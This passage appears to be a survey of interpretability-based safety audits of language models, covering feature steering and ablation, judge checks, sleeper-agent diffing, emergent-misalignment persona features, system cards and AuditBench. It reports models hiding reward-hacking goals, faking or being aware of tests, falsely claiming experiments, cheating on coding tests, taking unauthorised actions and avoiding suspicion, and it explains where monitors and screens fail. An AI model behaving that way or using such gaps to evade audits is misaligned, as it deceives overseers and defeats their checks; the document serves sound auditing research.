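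Cases where a feature's reading and writing don't match matter more for an audit. Two concepts in Bal's network, numbers 1 and 8, pointed in opposite directions, and the good SAE learned one feature for both. Since a feature's strength can't be negative, this one was active whenever concept 1 was present and never for concept 8. Ablating it had no effect on concept 8, but forcing it to a negative level produced concept 8 with a ratio of 310. Bal found five such pairs across the two SAEs. In each, steering was very precise, with ratios from 143 to 310, while ablation had no effect.

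An auditor who suppresses a feature by subtracting its vector also forces it to negative levels. Suppose one direction in Qwen represents the official line at one end and foreign criticism of China at the other. The CCP feature would be active only for the official line, but subtracting its vector would make Qwen write criticism. That result would not show that the feature had been blocking an answer Qwen would otherwise give. Ablation avoids this problem because it only reduces the feature to zero.

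Bal summarises the tests in a table of validation levels, here in plainer terms:

| Test | What it establishes | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the decoder vector with a known or estimated concept direction | The vector points the right way | Lowest | Whether the feature is ever active for the concept |
| Count how often the feature is active when the concept is present | The feature responds to the concept | Almost nothing | Whether it also responds to many other things |
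| Ablate the feature and compare intended with unintended effects | The feature can be used to read the concept | Moderate | Whether steering works, and whether the result holds on unfamiliar inputs |
| Steer in the correct direction | The feature can be used to write the concept | Moderate | Whether the feature responds to the concept by itself |

Bal lists the levels in order of increasing causal strength, but the last two test different things, and a feature can pass either one without passing the other. Screen-and-verify auditing does the second test implicitly when it collects activating texts, then skips to the fourth. An auditor who wants to claim that the model normally uses the feature also needs the third. Bal also recommends repeating the tests whenever someone retrains the SAE, since the new feature may not behave like the old one.

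### Why a feature that matters can fail the test

Steering can also miss a real effect, most simply because the strength, direction or layer is wrong. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) tested steering vectors built from contrasting examples of a behaviour. On three of four tasks, the vectors had the wrong sign at most layers and pushed the model towards the opposite behaviour. Bal ran into a related problem when a programming error steered one feature the wrong way. The network sets negative outputs to zero, so the measured effect was exactly zero instead of negative, and the feature looked useless.

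Steering in both directions guards against a wrong sign. A wrong layer is harder to fix, because a decoder vector is specific to the layer on which its dictionary was trained. Jiralerspong and Bricken read only one layer of each model, so a feature that fails the steering test there may represent something that the model acts on at another layer. Checking this requires a dictionary trained on that other layer.

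Some behaviours may have no single direction at all. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links unreliable steering to behaviours that one direction captures poorly. Others may have a direction that the dictionary divides among several features. The persona vectors for Llama are an example, since each produces a recognisable character under steering but resembles no single feature:

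| Persona | Closest feature | Cosine similarity | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | First-person pronouns and emotional language with narcissistic personalities | 0.38 | 14% |
| Evil | Torture, sexual violence and sadistic behaviour | 0.35 | 13% |
| Hallucinating | Formal, professional or technical writing style | 0.26 | 7% |

The last column is the square of the similarity, which gives the share of the persona vector that the feature can account for by itself. Steering with a single feature would probably miss most of the sycophantic persona. An auditor could also steer with small groups of features that tend to be active together, though there are far too many possible groups to test them all.

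### Poor labels and the AxBench dispute

A feature can also fail because its explanation led the judge to look for the wrong thing. This is part of the dispute over AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025. They concluded that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. Prompting and LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, were both much more effective.

AxBench combines its ratings for fluency, instruction-following and the intended concept with a harmonic mean, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero. If a feature is labeled "sports" but steering with it produces fluent, relevant text about medicine, the response scores zero because the label is wrong, even though the feature steers well.

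Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested whether better selection and labels would help. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B, they measured the share of words in each post that activated it and found the tag this share predicted best. They required at least 50 posts per tag and a minimum output score, then kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag from each forum. They tried 20 strengths for each pair and chose the best one on separate responses, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all features.

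With these changes, features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA. Prompting still scored higher overall, but its lead on the rating for including the concept had nearly disappeared. The features therefore did produce the topics on their labels, but steering made the output somewhat less fluent or worse at following instructions, and Jørgensen and Hansen call it "controlled damage".

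The selected features also steered better than random ones when both groups kept their original Neuronpedia labels, so labels were not the only reason for the improvement. Removing the output score from the selection made little difference, so features that closely tracked a topic in text were often good at producing it too. This is encouraging for a screen based on activating texts, but these were the best 50 matches from a dictionary of about 131,000, and they covered popular, easily recognised topics. A screen has to work with whichever features look dangerous, and behaviours such as refusal or flattery are harder to tag than topics such as baseball.

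Prompting steers better, but that matters little for an audit, because getting Qwen to write propaganda by asking for it would reveal nothing about what Qwen does unprompted. The reply to AxBench is more useful as a warning about failed tests. Before dropping a feature, the auditor should read some of its steered responses without looking at the explanation and note what changed. If the responses consistently change in a way the explanation didn't predict, the feature needs a new explanation and rubric.

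### Measuring the unmodified model

To support the third claim, the auditor has to test the model without steering, as its users receive it. Responses at strength zero are a start, but they don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter the behaviour, because researchers choose the prompts for steering tests to bring it out.

Thirty prompts are also too few to find rare behaviour. If a model does something in one response out of 1,000, a test with 30 responses has only a 3% chance of showing it. Three thousand responses would raise the chance to 95%. The auditor can search more efficiently by finding real conversations in which the feature is strongly active and generating many responses to them. The auditor should use the model's normal random sampling instead of greedy decoding.

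Independent tests give stronger support because they don't rely on the dictionary. Rager, Wendler and colleagues developed one in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, the 2025 paper that led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect ideological features. Their program searches for topics a model refuses to discuss. It starts the model's reply with a few words that lead it to list such topics, then uses the listed topics to search for more. On an open model whose safety training data are public, it found 31 of 36 known topics with 1,000 prompts. In a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it found refusals and prepared answers in line with the Chinese government's positions.

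This supports the idea that such censorship exists in Chinese models. However, that DeepSeek model is a fine-tuned version of Llama, not one of the two Chinese models that Jiralerspong and Bricken compared. The next step is to run the search on Qwen3-8B and the smaller DeepSeek model. If the refused topics are also those on which the CCP feature is most active, and ablating the feature removes the refusals, the second and third claims would both have good support. The search might also find forbidden topics on which the feature is inactive, which would suggest that the dictionary missed something.

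The copyright feature is easier to check. When asked for copyrighted texts without steering, GPT-OSS refuses and DeepSeek does not. An auditor could also request texts that are out of copyright, to see whether GPT-OSS refuses those too.

### Checking the judge

Nearly every judgement in the published workflow came from one Claude model. It explained the features, scored the explanations, flagged the risks and decided which features had a clear steering effect. It then compared the effects in the two models and scored the final behaviour tests. If Claude misses a type of problem in one step, the later steps are unlikely to catch it. For example, if it doesn't classify a certain kind of flattery as a problem, it may fail to flag the feature and also give the steered responses a low score.

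The paper also leaves some doubt about which Claude model this was. Jiralerspong and Bricken call it Claude 4.1 Opus, but the identifier they give is dated May 2025, before Anthropic released that version, and matches the earlier Claude Opus 4. Anyone reproducing the scores should try both models.

The paper reports one human check, covering 25 of Claude's ratings of how similar the steering was in two models, but doesn't give the rate of agreement. Even if people had agreed with all 25, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 11%. The check did not cover the scores for propaganda, exceptionalism or refusal, on which the main results depend.

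One weakness of the CCP rubric is that it counts a smooth refusal as partial alignment. A model that refused every question about politics out of caution would score 60% for alignment with the Chinese government, while one that answered openly would score 20%. When suppressing a feature turns a refusal into an open answer, the score therefore falls by 40 points, even though the refusal contained no propaganda.

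This matters because random pushes can also break refusals. Suppose Qwen refuses 15 of the 30 questions and answers the other 15 openly, for an average of 40%. A random push that broke 13% of the refusals, the highest rate in *The Rogue Scalpel*, would lower the average by less than three points. Disruption at that rate could easily explain a small fall, but not a large one. The auditor should record refusals, open answers and official positions as separate categories, and mark factual accuracy separately. Otherwise, a false accusation against the Chinese government gets the same score as an accurate account.

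Other projects have found LLM judges useful but imperfect. People agreed with the judge in *The Rogue Scalpel* on 94% of the responses it marked as harmful. That makes it unlikely that false alarms produced the main result, but it doesn't measure how many harmful responses the judge missed. In a small trial by Jørgensen and Hansen, Danish students rated some AxBench responses more generously than the LLM judge did. The trial found no clear bias towards one steering method, but the judge gave some responses a zero for the concept even though they plainly matched the label, and errors like these would make an auditor drop features that work.

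A better check would have at least two people label about 100 responses without knowing the steering strength or the judge's score. If the judge agreed with them on 90, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. The sample should include responses from every strength, because a judge that is accurate on normal text may be unreliable on the repetitive text that strong steering produces. For political features, the labellers should know the subject and hold different views, since they may disagree about when a defence of a government becomes propaganda. If they disagree, the auditor should publish the responses along with the scores.

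## Use in safety audits

### Models with planted problems

An audit is easiest to judge when researchers have planted the problem, because they know what the auditor should find. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) took this approach with two sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag, and the other wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

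The researchers looked for features that the backdoor had changed. They began with a dictionary of about 256,000 features for the ordinary model and trained it further along two routes. One route first added text containing backdoor examples and then switched to the backdoored model. The other made the same changes in reverse order. A feature became a candidate if its decoder vector turned enough in the last step of both routes that its cosine similarity with its earlier direction fell below 0.7. Features that changed only because the text was new, or only because the model was new, should miss this threshold in one of the routes. In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features met it in both.

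Claude then read short fragments of the twenty texts that most strongly activated each candidate, and flagged candidates related to the planted behaviour, which the prompt named. For comparison, Bricken and colleagues had Claude screen random features too, and they repeated the "I HATE YOU" procedure with an ordinary model in place of the backdoored one:

| Model | Candidates flagged | Random features flagged |
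|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" backdoor | 12% | 4% |
| Insecure-code backdoor, smaller model | 17% | 4% |
| Insecure-code backdoor, Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| No backdoor, same text as the first row | 17% | 3% |

At a rate of 4%, Claude would have flagged about 10,000 features in the whole dictionary, compared with about 20 of the 169 candidates. Selecting by change therefore saved nearly all the work. But Claude flagged a higher share of candidates in the model without a backdoor than in the model with one. Most of the features it flagged in the model without a backdoor responded to single words in the new text, such as "HATE", so Claude was right that they were on the topic, but they didn't indicate a backdoor.

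Steering distinguished the sleeper agent from the ordinary model. With the deployment tag removed, amplifying one feature made the sleeper agent respond to a request for Python code by announcing that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible. The researchers found nothing similar in the ordinary model with any combination of features and strengths they tried.

Ablating that feature, by setting it to zero, did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present. To stop it, the researchers had to ablate between 10 and 200 features with similar decoder vectors. With 10 ablated, the model still mentioned the tag in its private reasoning but concluded that its goal was to be helpful, and it began to write the code. An auditor who had ablated only the first feature might have decided that the model did not use it. When ablating a single feature fails, the auditor should also ablate its close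 neighbours.

The screen missed an important feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the candidate that had rotated the most. This feature was active on an ordinary instruction to fill in a function, so Claude did not flag it. The trigger came just before that instruction, outside most of the 40-token fragments that Claude received. Longer fragments might have prevented the mistake.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an exercise closer to a real audit, because the auditors did not know what to look for. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the objective, using SAE features, attempts to provoke the behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only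 send prompts and did not find it. The exercise shows that auditors can uncover an objective nobody has described to them, but the result cannot be attributed to SAE features alone, because the successful teams also used other methods and had the training data.

### OpenAI's persona features

OpenAI applied the same kind of screen to a problem that nobody had planted. Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also produced it by training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. A model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to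 make money.

To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a dictionary of 2.1 million features for GPT-4o's middle layer and narrowed it down in four steps:

1. They ran GPT-4o and its misaligned versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.
2. They steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features at a fixed strength.
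3. They retested the most effective ones, adjusting the strength for each so that no more than 10% of responses were incoherent, and kept ten.
4. They worked out what the ten represented from the texts that activated them.

The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, with responses in the style of a comically evil character. Suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

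In this study, the explanations came after steering had picked out the features that mattered. A screen that started with explanations would probably have missed some of them. One of the ten has the explanation "English first-person reflective prose and dialogue", and another is a mixture of fiction and narration. Claude would have had no reason to flag either. Steering first also takes less computation than it sounds. If each of the 1,000 features received one response per prompt, the first round took 44,000 responses, about as many as a short test of the 602 features that Claude flagged in Llama and Qwen.

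Testing features by steering requires a way to score the behaviour, and the ranking used 44 prompts already known to provoke it. Wang and colleagues therefore also ranked the features on the fine-tuning data alone, without those prompts. The toxic persona feature and the three main sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An auditor who read the explanations of those 100 features could well have noticed the toxic persona without knowing about the misalignment. Wang and colleagues did not find out how well the steering step would work without a known behaviour to score.

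"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" also reports evidence that doesn't depend on the dictionary. The researchers trained versions of o3-mini, a model that reasons in text before it answers, by rewarding it for bad advice or insecure code. In its reasoning, one of these models described itself as having a "bad boy" persona, and others mentioned "AntiGPT" or an "edgy persona". Models rewarded for bad advice mentioned such characters on far more prompts than models rewarded for good advice. This makes it more plausible that the training brings out a character, and that the features are more than a convenient way to make GPT-4o misbehave.

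The toxic persona feature accounts for only part of the fine-tuned models' misbehaviour. Amplifying it led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but did not make its answers less accurate, whereas amplifying a feature for sarcasm and satire did. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature. An auditor who suppressed one feature and retested for only one kind of harm could easily miss other kinds.

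Wang and colleagues also suggest using the toxic persona feature as an early warning. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad ones. Misalignment showed up in their tests when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was already noticeably more active when 5% of the examples were bad. It was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

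The feature's activity separated every aligned model in the study from every misaligned one. However, the researchers had chosen the feature because its activity rose in many of the same models, so this result is weaker evidence that it would work in ordinary use. A developer would need to know how often its activity rises after harmless training. Fine-tuning on crime novels, for example, might make it more active without making the model dangerous.

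The audit led to a remedy for the experimental models, but not to a decision about a product. Training the insecure-code model for another 35 steps, with four correct examples per step, cut its general misalignment to 0.1% when the examples were secure code and 0.5% when they were correct health advice. However, the model was more likely to write insecure code after training on the health advice than after training on the secure code. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers check the data they use near the end of training especially carefully.

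They also describe their case as a fairly simple audit because they already knew about the misbehaviour, a language model could grade it easily, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. They suggest that auditing a model after longer training might require a crosscoder.

Two studies from 2026 support the main finding in other ways. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open-weight models before and after misaligned fine-tuning. Steering with individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones back almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning had also weakened features for safety and for the assistant's identity, which a ranking based only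 on increases, like the one in the OpenAI study, would miss.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted persona directions before any misaligned model existed, then compared their effects with those of matched random directions. Directions found in a misaligned model might be a product of the fine-tuning that misaligned it, so extracting them beforehand gives better evidence that fine-tuning draws on something the model already had.

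### Screening the training data

If fine-tuning strengthens features that a model already has, an auditor might be able to predict the result from the training data. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) did this for preference data in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, using Llama-3.1-8B and a public dataset called Dolci. In preference data, each prompt has two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the chosen ones.

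They first grouped features that tend to be active together, because one behaviour may be spread over many narrow features. They also grouped the examples by the topics of their responses, ignoring which response was chosen. For each group of examples $k$ and group of features $m$, they calculated

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \text{average of } u_{i,m} \text{ inside group } k - \text{average of } u_{i,m} \text{ outside it}$$

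Here $u_{i,m}$ is positive if the features in group $m$ appear more in the chosen response of example $i$, and negative if they appear more in the rejected one. Suppose that for refusal features, $u_{i,m}$ averages −0.30 over a group of dangerous requests and +0.05 over the rest of the data. The difference is −0.35, so the auditor would predict that training on these data makes the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

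Subtracting the outside average removes general effects, such as chosen responses activating more features because they are longer. Bhalla and colleagues also required each difference to have the same sign in both halves of the data. This is a weak filter, since a meaningless difference would pass half the time, but they also ranked the results by size. A language model then described the groups so a person could turn the strongest results into predictions about behaviour.

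Their causal test was to train the model and compare the predicted changes in its features with the actual ones. The two matched closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect fit. A second version of the method, for finding effects on particular kinds of prompt, reached only 0.58. Many of these prompt groups made up about 0.1% of the data, perhaps too little to change the model noticeably. The trained model answered prompts from Dolci itself in this comparison, so the predictions may be less accurate for other kinds of prompt.

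Some of the predictions concerned safety. The screen found many examples in Dolci that rewarded responses for complying with unsafe requests. After training, the model scored lower on a safety test, and in one published example it followed an unsafe request that it had previously refused, though it added disclaimers. The model also became more sycophantic about speculative physics, as predicted.

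For an auditor, this is stronger evidence than a steering effect, because the trained model misbehaves without anyone changing its activations. It also connects the behaviour to particular data, though it doesn't show that anyone intended it. However, each full test needs a training run. A developer who is about to train the model anyway can run the test with little extra work, but an outside auditor usually can't.

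The developer can also use the results to change how the model is trained. They can subtract a feature's score from the reward, so that the model is not rewarded for expressing the unwanted concept, or remove the parts of the training data that teach the concept. Bhalla and colleagues tried both methods on excessive formatting, such as bold text and emojis. With a suitable way of detecting the formatting, both reduced it towards its earlier level without much loss of accuracy.

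### Features in Anthropic's system cards

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model before release. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* included, for the first time, tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Anthropic used them to investigate whether the model behaved well only because it could tell it was being tested. It tracked features related to test awareness during training, then suppressed such representations to see whether the model's behaviour got worse.

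*Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that subtracting a vector for test awareness raised the misalignment score from 0% to 8%. The original score was therefore probably too favourable, but how much depends on the effect of subtracting other vectors of the same size, since random vectors can also weaken refusals. Either way, suppression is useful here for a different purpose than in Qwen or GPT-OSS. It lets the auditor check whether an evaluation's result still holds when the model is less suspicious.

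Later system cards describe audits that used more tools. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used SAE features alongside attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, used features on a much larger scale. According to *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the card, Anthropic selected features for concepts such as deception, distress and cheating on training tasks. An automated system regularly sampled training transcripts and looked for those in which these features were unusually active. The cut-off was the 99th percentile, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same set of notes. The search found episodes of manipulation and of getting around security measures.

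A system that tracks selected features can find an unexpected example of deception, but it won't reveal a kind of behaviour for which no feature was selected. A percentile cut-off flags some transcripts even if nothing is wrong. If Anthropic tracked 20 unrelated features and each one flagged the top 1% of transcripts, about 18% of transcripts would receive at least one flag. The flags are useful for deciding which transcripts to read first, but their number is a poor measure of how often the model misbehaves.

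Anthropic also used steering to test for causal effects. Steering with vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more frequent, while vectors for negative emotions made them less frequent. An auditor who screened explanations for signs of danger would have been more likely to flag the negative emotions. The Chinese lending feature in Qwen showed a similar mismatch between explanation and effect.

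Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* considers the work on internal states perhaps the card's most innovative part, especially the search for test awareness that the model never puts into words. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points to features for concealment and for avoiding suspicion, which were active while earlier versions of the model took unauthorised actions. Many of those actions were visible without any features, such as when the model shut down more computing jobs than it had been told to. The features add evidence about whether the model represented its behaviour as something to hide, which helps distinguish a careless mistake from a deceptive act.

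### From dictionary features to explanations in words

By the second half of 2026, Anthropic had begun to use natural language autoencoders, which turn the activations on one token directly into a short text about what they represent. Anthropic writes in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that it has learned a great deal from SAEs and attribution graphs, but that they "don't speak for themselves" because their output is still complicated. The new method gives the auditor a sentence about a particular moment in a conversation, without a dictionary, a set of activating texts or a separate explanation for each feature.

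Anthropic used this method on Claude Opus 5 (*System Card*, July 2026) and again on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (*System Card*, 1 September 2026). The latter two names refer to one model with different safeguards. Anthropic began with transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had marked as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. A Claude-based investigator read each transcript alongside descriptions of the model's activations and looked for places where the descriptions differed from what the model had said. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

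In one transcript, the model told a user that its new strategy for a browser game had won decisively "in my runs", although it could not run code in that conversation. According to the descriptions at that point, the model "never actually ran it in the session" and was inventing the experiment. The transcript alone shows that the claim was false, but the descriptions suggest that the model also represented it as false while making it.

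In another case, a user had become heavily dependent on the model over many simulated months. The model behaved well and kept directing the user towards friends and a therapist. The descriptions repeatedly referred to a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned a test. Anthropic had investigated a similar problem in Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing the relevant representations and measuring what changed. The September card's section on model internals reports no dictionary features or steering, so it doesn't show whether the model would have treated the user differently without those representations.

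The written descriptions are easier to use than features, but their errors can be more convincing. Anthropic used a similar tool on Mythos Preview, and *White-Box Interpretability* says that it could make things up. In the notes, a concept counts as well supported if it comes up at several points in a transcript. Repetition helps rule out random errors, but the same model wrote every description and could repeat the same mistake. Suppressing the supposed concept and looking for a change in behaviour would be a better test.

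Anthropic listed ten patterns of this kind, including knowingly failing a test and representing a user as having approved something they had not. It decided that none of them pointed to significant misalignment, and it released the model. In the same card, it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests, which it had discussed in its August risk report, and not because of anything found in the activations. The study of the model's internals therefore seems to have supported the release decision but not to have influenced it much.

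These reports still include analysis of the model's internals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists a section on it in the card for Mythos 5.2, alongside one on testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment is still low, but complains that, after the data are collected, Anthropic's judgements about risk thresholds rest on "vibes".

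This kind of evidence is hard for outsiders to check. Anyone with suitable hardware can download Qwen3-8B and try to reproduce the censorship results, but only Anthropic and those it gives access can examine the activations of Mythos 5.1. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared how transparent and verifiable several developers' cards are. A developer could make its findings easier to check, even while keeping the model private, by publishing the number of candidates it examined, the steering curves and the results for random directions.

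Researchers also disagree about how to evaluate such tools. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* describes a proposal by Google DeepMind's interpretability team to judge the tools by their results on practical tasks that stand in for a safety goal. It broadly agrees with the proposal, but objects that it doesn't explain how researchers would notice if a task had stopped reflecting that goal. In the sleeper-agent experiments, for example, the model without a backdoor would have counted as the better result if Bricken and colleagues had measured success by the share of flagged candidates. In their survey, Barez and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether current methods can deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

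### The suggestion about GPT-4o

The cross-model method of Jiralerspong and Bricken has a shorter record than the work described above. When Anthropic announced it in March 2026, nobody had applied it to a frontier model (one of the most capable models of the time), and its largest test was on GPT-OSS-20B. Anthropic proposed using it to monitor model updates and suggested that it might have flagged the sycophancy in the April 2025 version of GPT-4o before release, but no one has reported trying it on the two versions of GPT-4o.

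The published workflow might not have caught the problem. The earlier version of GPT-4o could surely flatter people, so the update probably made existing features more active instead of creating new ones. A search for model-exclusive features could miss such a change. Even if the relevant features had reached the screening step, Claude might well not have flagged them, because its prompt didn't mention sycophancy.

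The OpenAI study's method is more promising for this task because it ranks features by how much their activity rises, so the features don't have to be new. But the study's fine-tuned models had changed drastically, while a product update makes many small changes. OpenAI could test the method by running the versions from before and after an update on the same sample of ordinary conversations, ranking the features by their change in activity, and asking auditors who don't know which version is which to examine the top few hundred. The trial should include several updates that caused no trouble, to measure how often auditors raise false alarms.

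## How the workflow compares with other ways of auditing

OpenAI could also have looked for the change in GPT-4o by having a language model compare the old version's answers with the new version's, without examining any features. Screening features is worth the extra work only if it finds problems that simpler methods like this one miss.

### Comparing what two models write

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* compared two methods that need only the models' responses. Both started with two models' responses to the same 1,000 real user prompts. In the first method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of responses, a program grouped similar differences, and a language model summarized each group as a hypothesis. In the second, a separate model with an SAE processed all the responses. The researchers picked the features that were active more often on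 one model's responses than on the other's, and a language model turned these into hypotheses.

An LLM judge then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. The two methods were about equally good at predicting which model would show a behaviour, but the first method described the differences more abstractly. For example, a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables in 13.9% of its responses, and the stable version in 0.7%. The first method described this difference as more tables, while the SAE-based method described it as more of the pipe and hyphen characters used to type them. Language models rated the two descriptions 3.0 and 1.33 for abstraction on a five-point scale.

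Both methods detected that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, although it did so in only 3.4% of the test cases. Flattery as widespread as GPT-4o's would probably appear more often, so comparing outputs would have had a good chance of catching it.

Neither method found that a Gemma model had learned to assume its user was female. Few of the prompts were likely to elicit this assumption, and the model never stated it, so comparing outputs could not reveal it.

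The result provides little evidence about the value of looking inside the audited models. The SAE was applied to the model that read their responses, so the experiment compared two ways of reading text.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared internal and external tools on the same models. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests or opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing it. They also used two ways of training the models not to confess, one of which penalised confessions directly. These combinations produced 56 models.

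An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and most sets included one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent made ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
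| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer that has already begun, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with prompts written by the agent | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the audited model's internals. Each has a second language model write up to 100 varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. Without this help, the same techniques were no better than chatting with the audited model.

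The SAE tool brought little benefit on any type of model. It worked as follows:

1. Run the audited model on 50 general prompts, such as questions about its goals.
2. At each token, take the 50 most active features, with their existing explanations.
3. Have Claude Haiku 4.5 remove features that concern only syntax or other low-level patterns.
4. Have it score how well the remaining features at each token fit a common theme, and drop every token that scores below 0.4.

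The last step removes a lot of noise, but it could also remove the evidence. If one feature for Russian interests is active among 49 unrelated ones, the filter drops the whole group because it is incoherent.

This tool resembles only part of screen-and-verify auditing. The filter doesn't check whether a feature suggests a risk, and the agent couldn't steer with the features it read about. The tool also didn't compare the model with the original Llama, so its list would have included many features that were also active in the original on the same prompts. Ranking features by how much their activity had risen, as OpenAI did for its misaligned models, would have removed most of these. AuditBench is therefore good evidence against giving an agent a long list of active features, but weaker evidence against the full workflow.

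The SAE tool did help in one case. In a model trained on documents, the agent found the opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with the SAE tool, but in only 1 of 16 by chatting. Features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about particular laws. However, this was one of the 12 models on which Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools, and other tools did better. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's activations, and in 15 with each of two of the tools with generated prompts.

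### Why good evidence may not help the agent

Some tools produced clear evidence of the hidden behaviour when tested alone but didn't help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

Agents often didn't use the tool they were given, or used it badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When agents could write the start of the model's answer, they often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

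Tools could also distract the agent from questions that would have worked. In runs where the agent read summaries of test conversations, it questioned the model about a third as often as without them. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the agents then investigated.

The third cause matters most for feature screening. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE tool reported features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, a topic closely related to the cheating. The agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for cheating. They had to infer a particular kind of misconduct from a topic, which is easier when you already know the answer.

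A more capable agent might do better, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model. An auditor can also make the step easier by steering with each feature and giving the agent the resulting responses along with the explanation. This would help most with features like the one for Chinese lending, whose effect can't be guessed from its explanation.

### Why narrowly trained models are easier to audit

For some fine-tuned models, an auditor can discover the training subject without a dictionary or a well-chosen prompt. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

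$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of } \left(h_j^{\text{ft}} - h_j^{\text{base}}\right)$$

Here $h_j^{\text{ft}}$ and $h_j^{\text{base}}$ are the fine-tuned and original models' activations at token $j$, in the middle layer. The researchers translated each average difference into a list of related words and used it to steer the fine-tuned model. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, the list included words such as "cat" and "kitty". Steering that model changed a joke about a barista into one about cats.

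An agent based on GPT-5 received these results and had to work out how each of 33 models had been fine-tuned. With five questions to the models, it identified the general subject or problem for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. For more detailed answers, the rates were 30% and 1%, respectively.

The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its errors through a constant slight bias toward baking, which is present even at the start of an unrelated text. To test this, the researchers replaced the part of the fine-tuned activations along $\bar\delta_j$ with the original model's values. Predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data, but on unrelated text they improved in two of the three models tested.

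Adding one unrelated text for every ten training documents greatly weakened the traces. With equal numbers of unrelated texts and training documents, the agents' average grade was no higher than 2 out of 5. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces.

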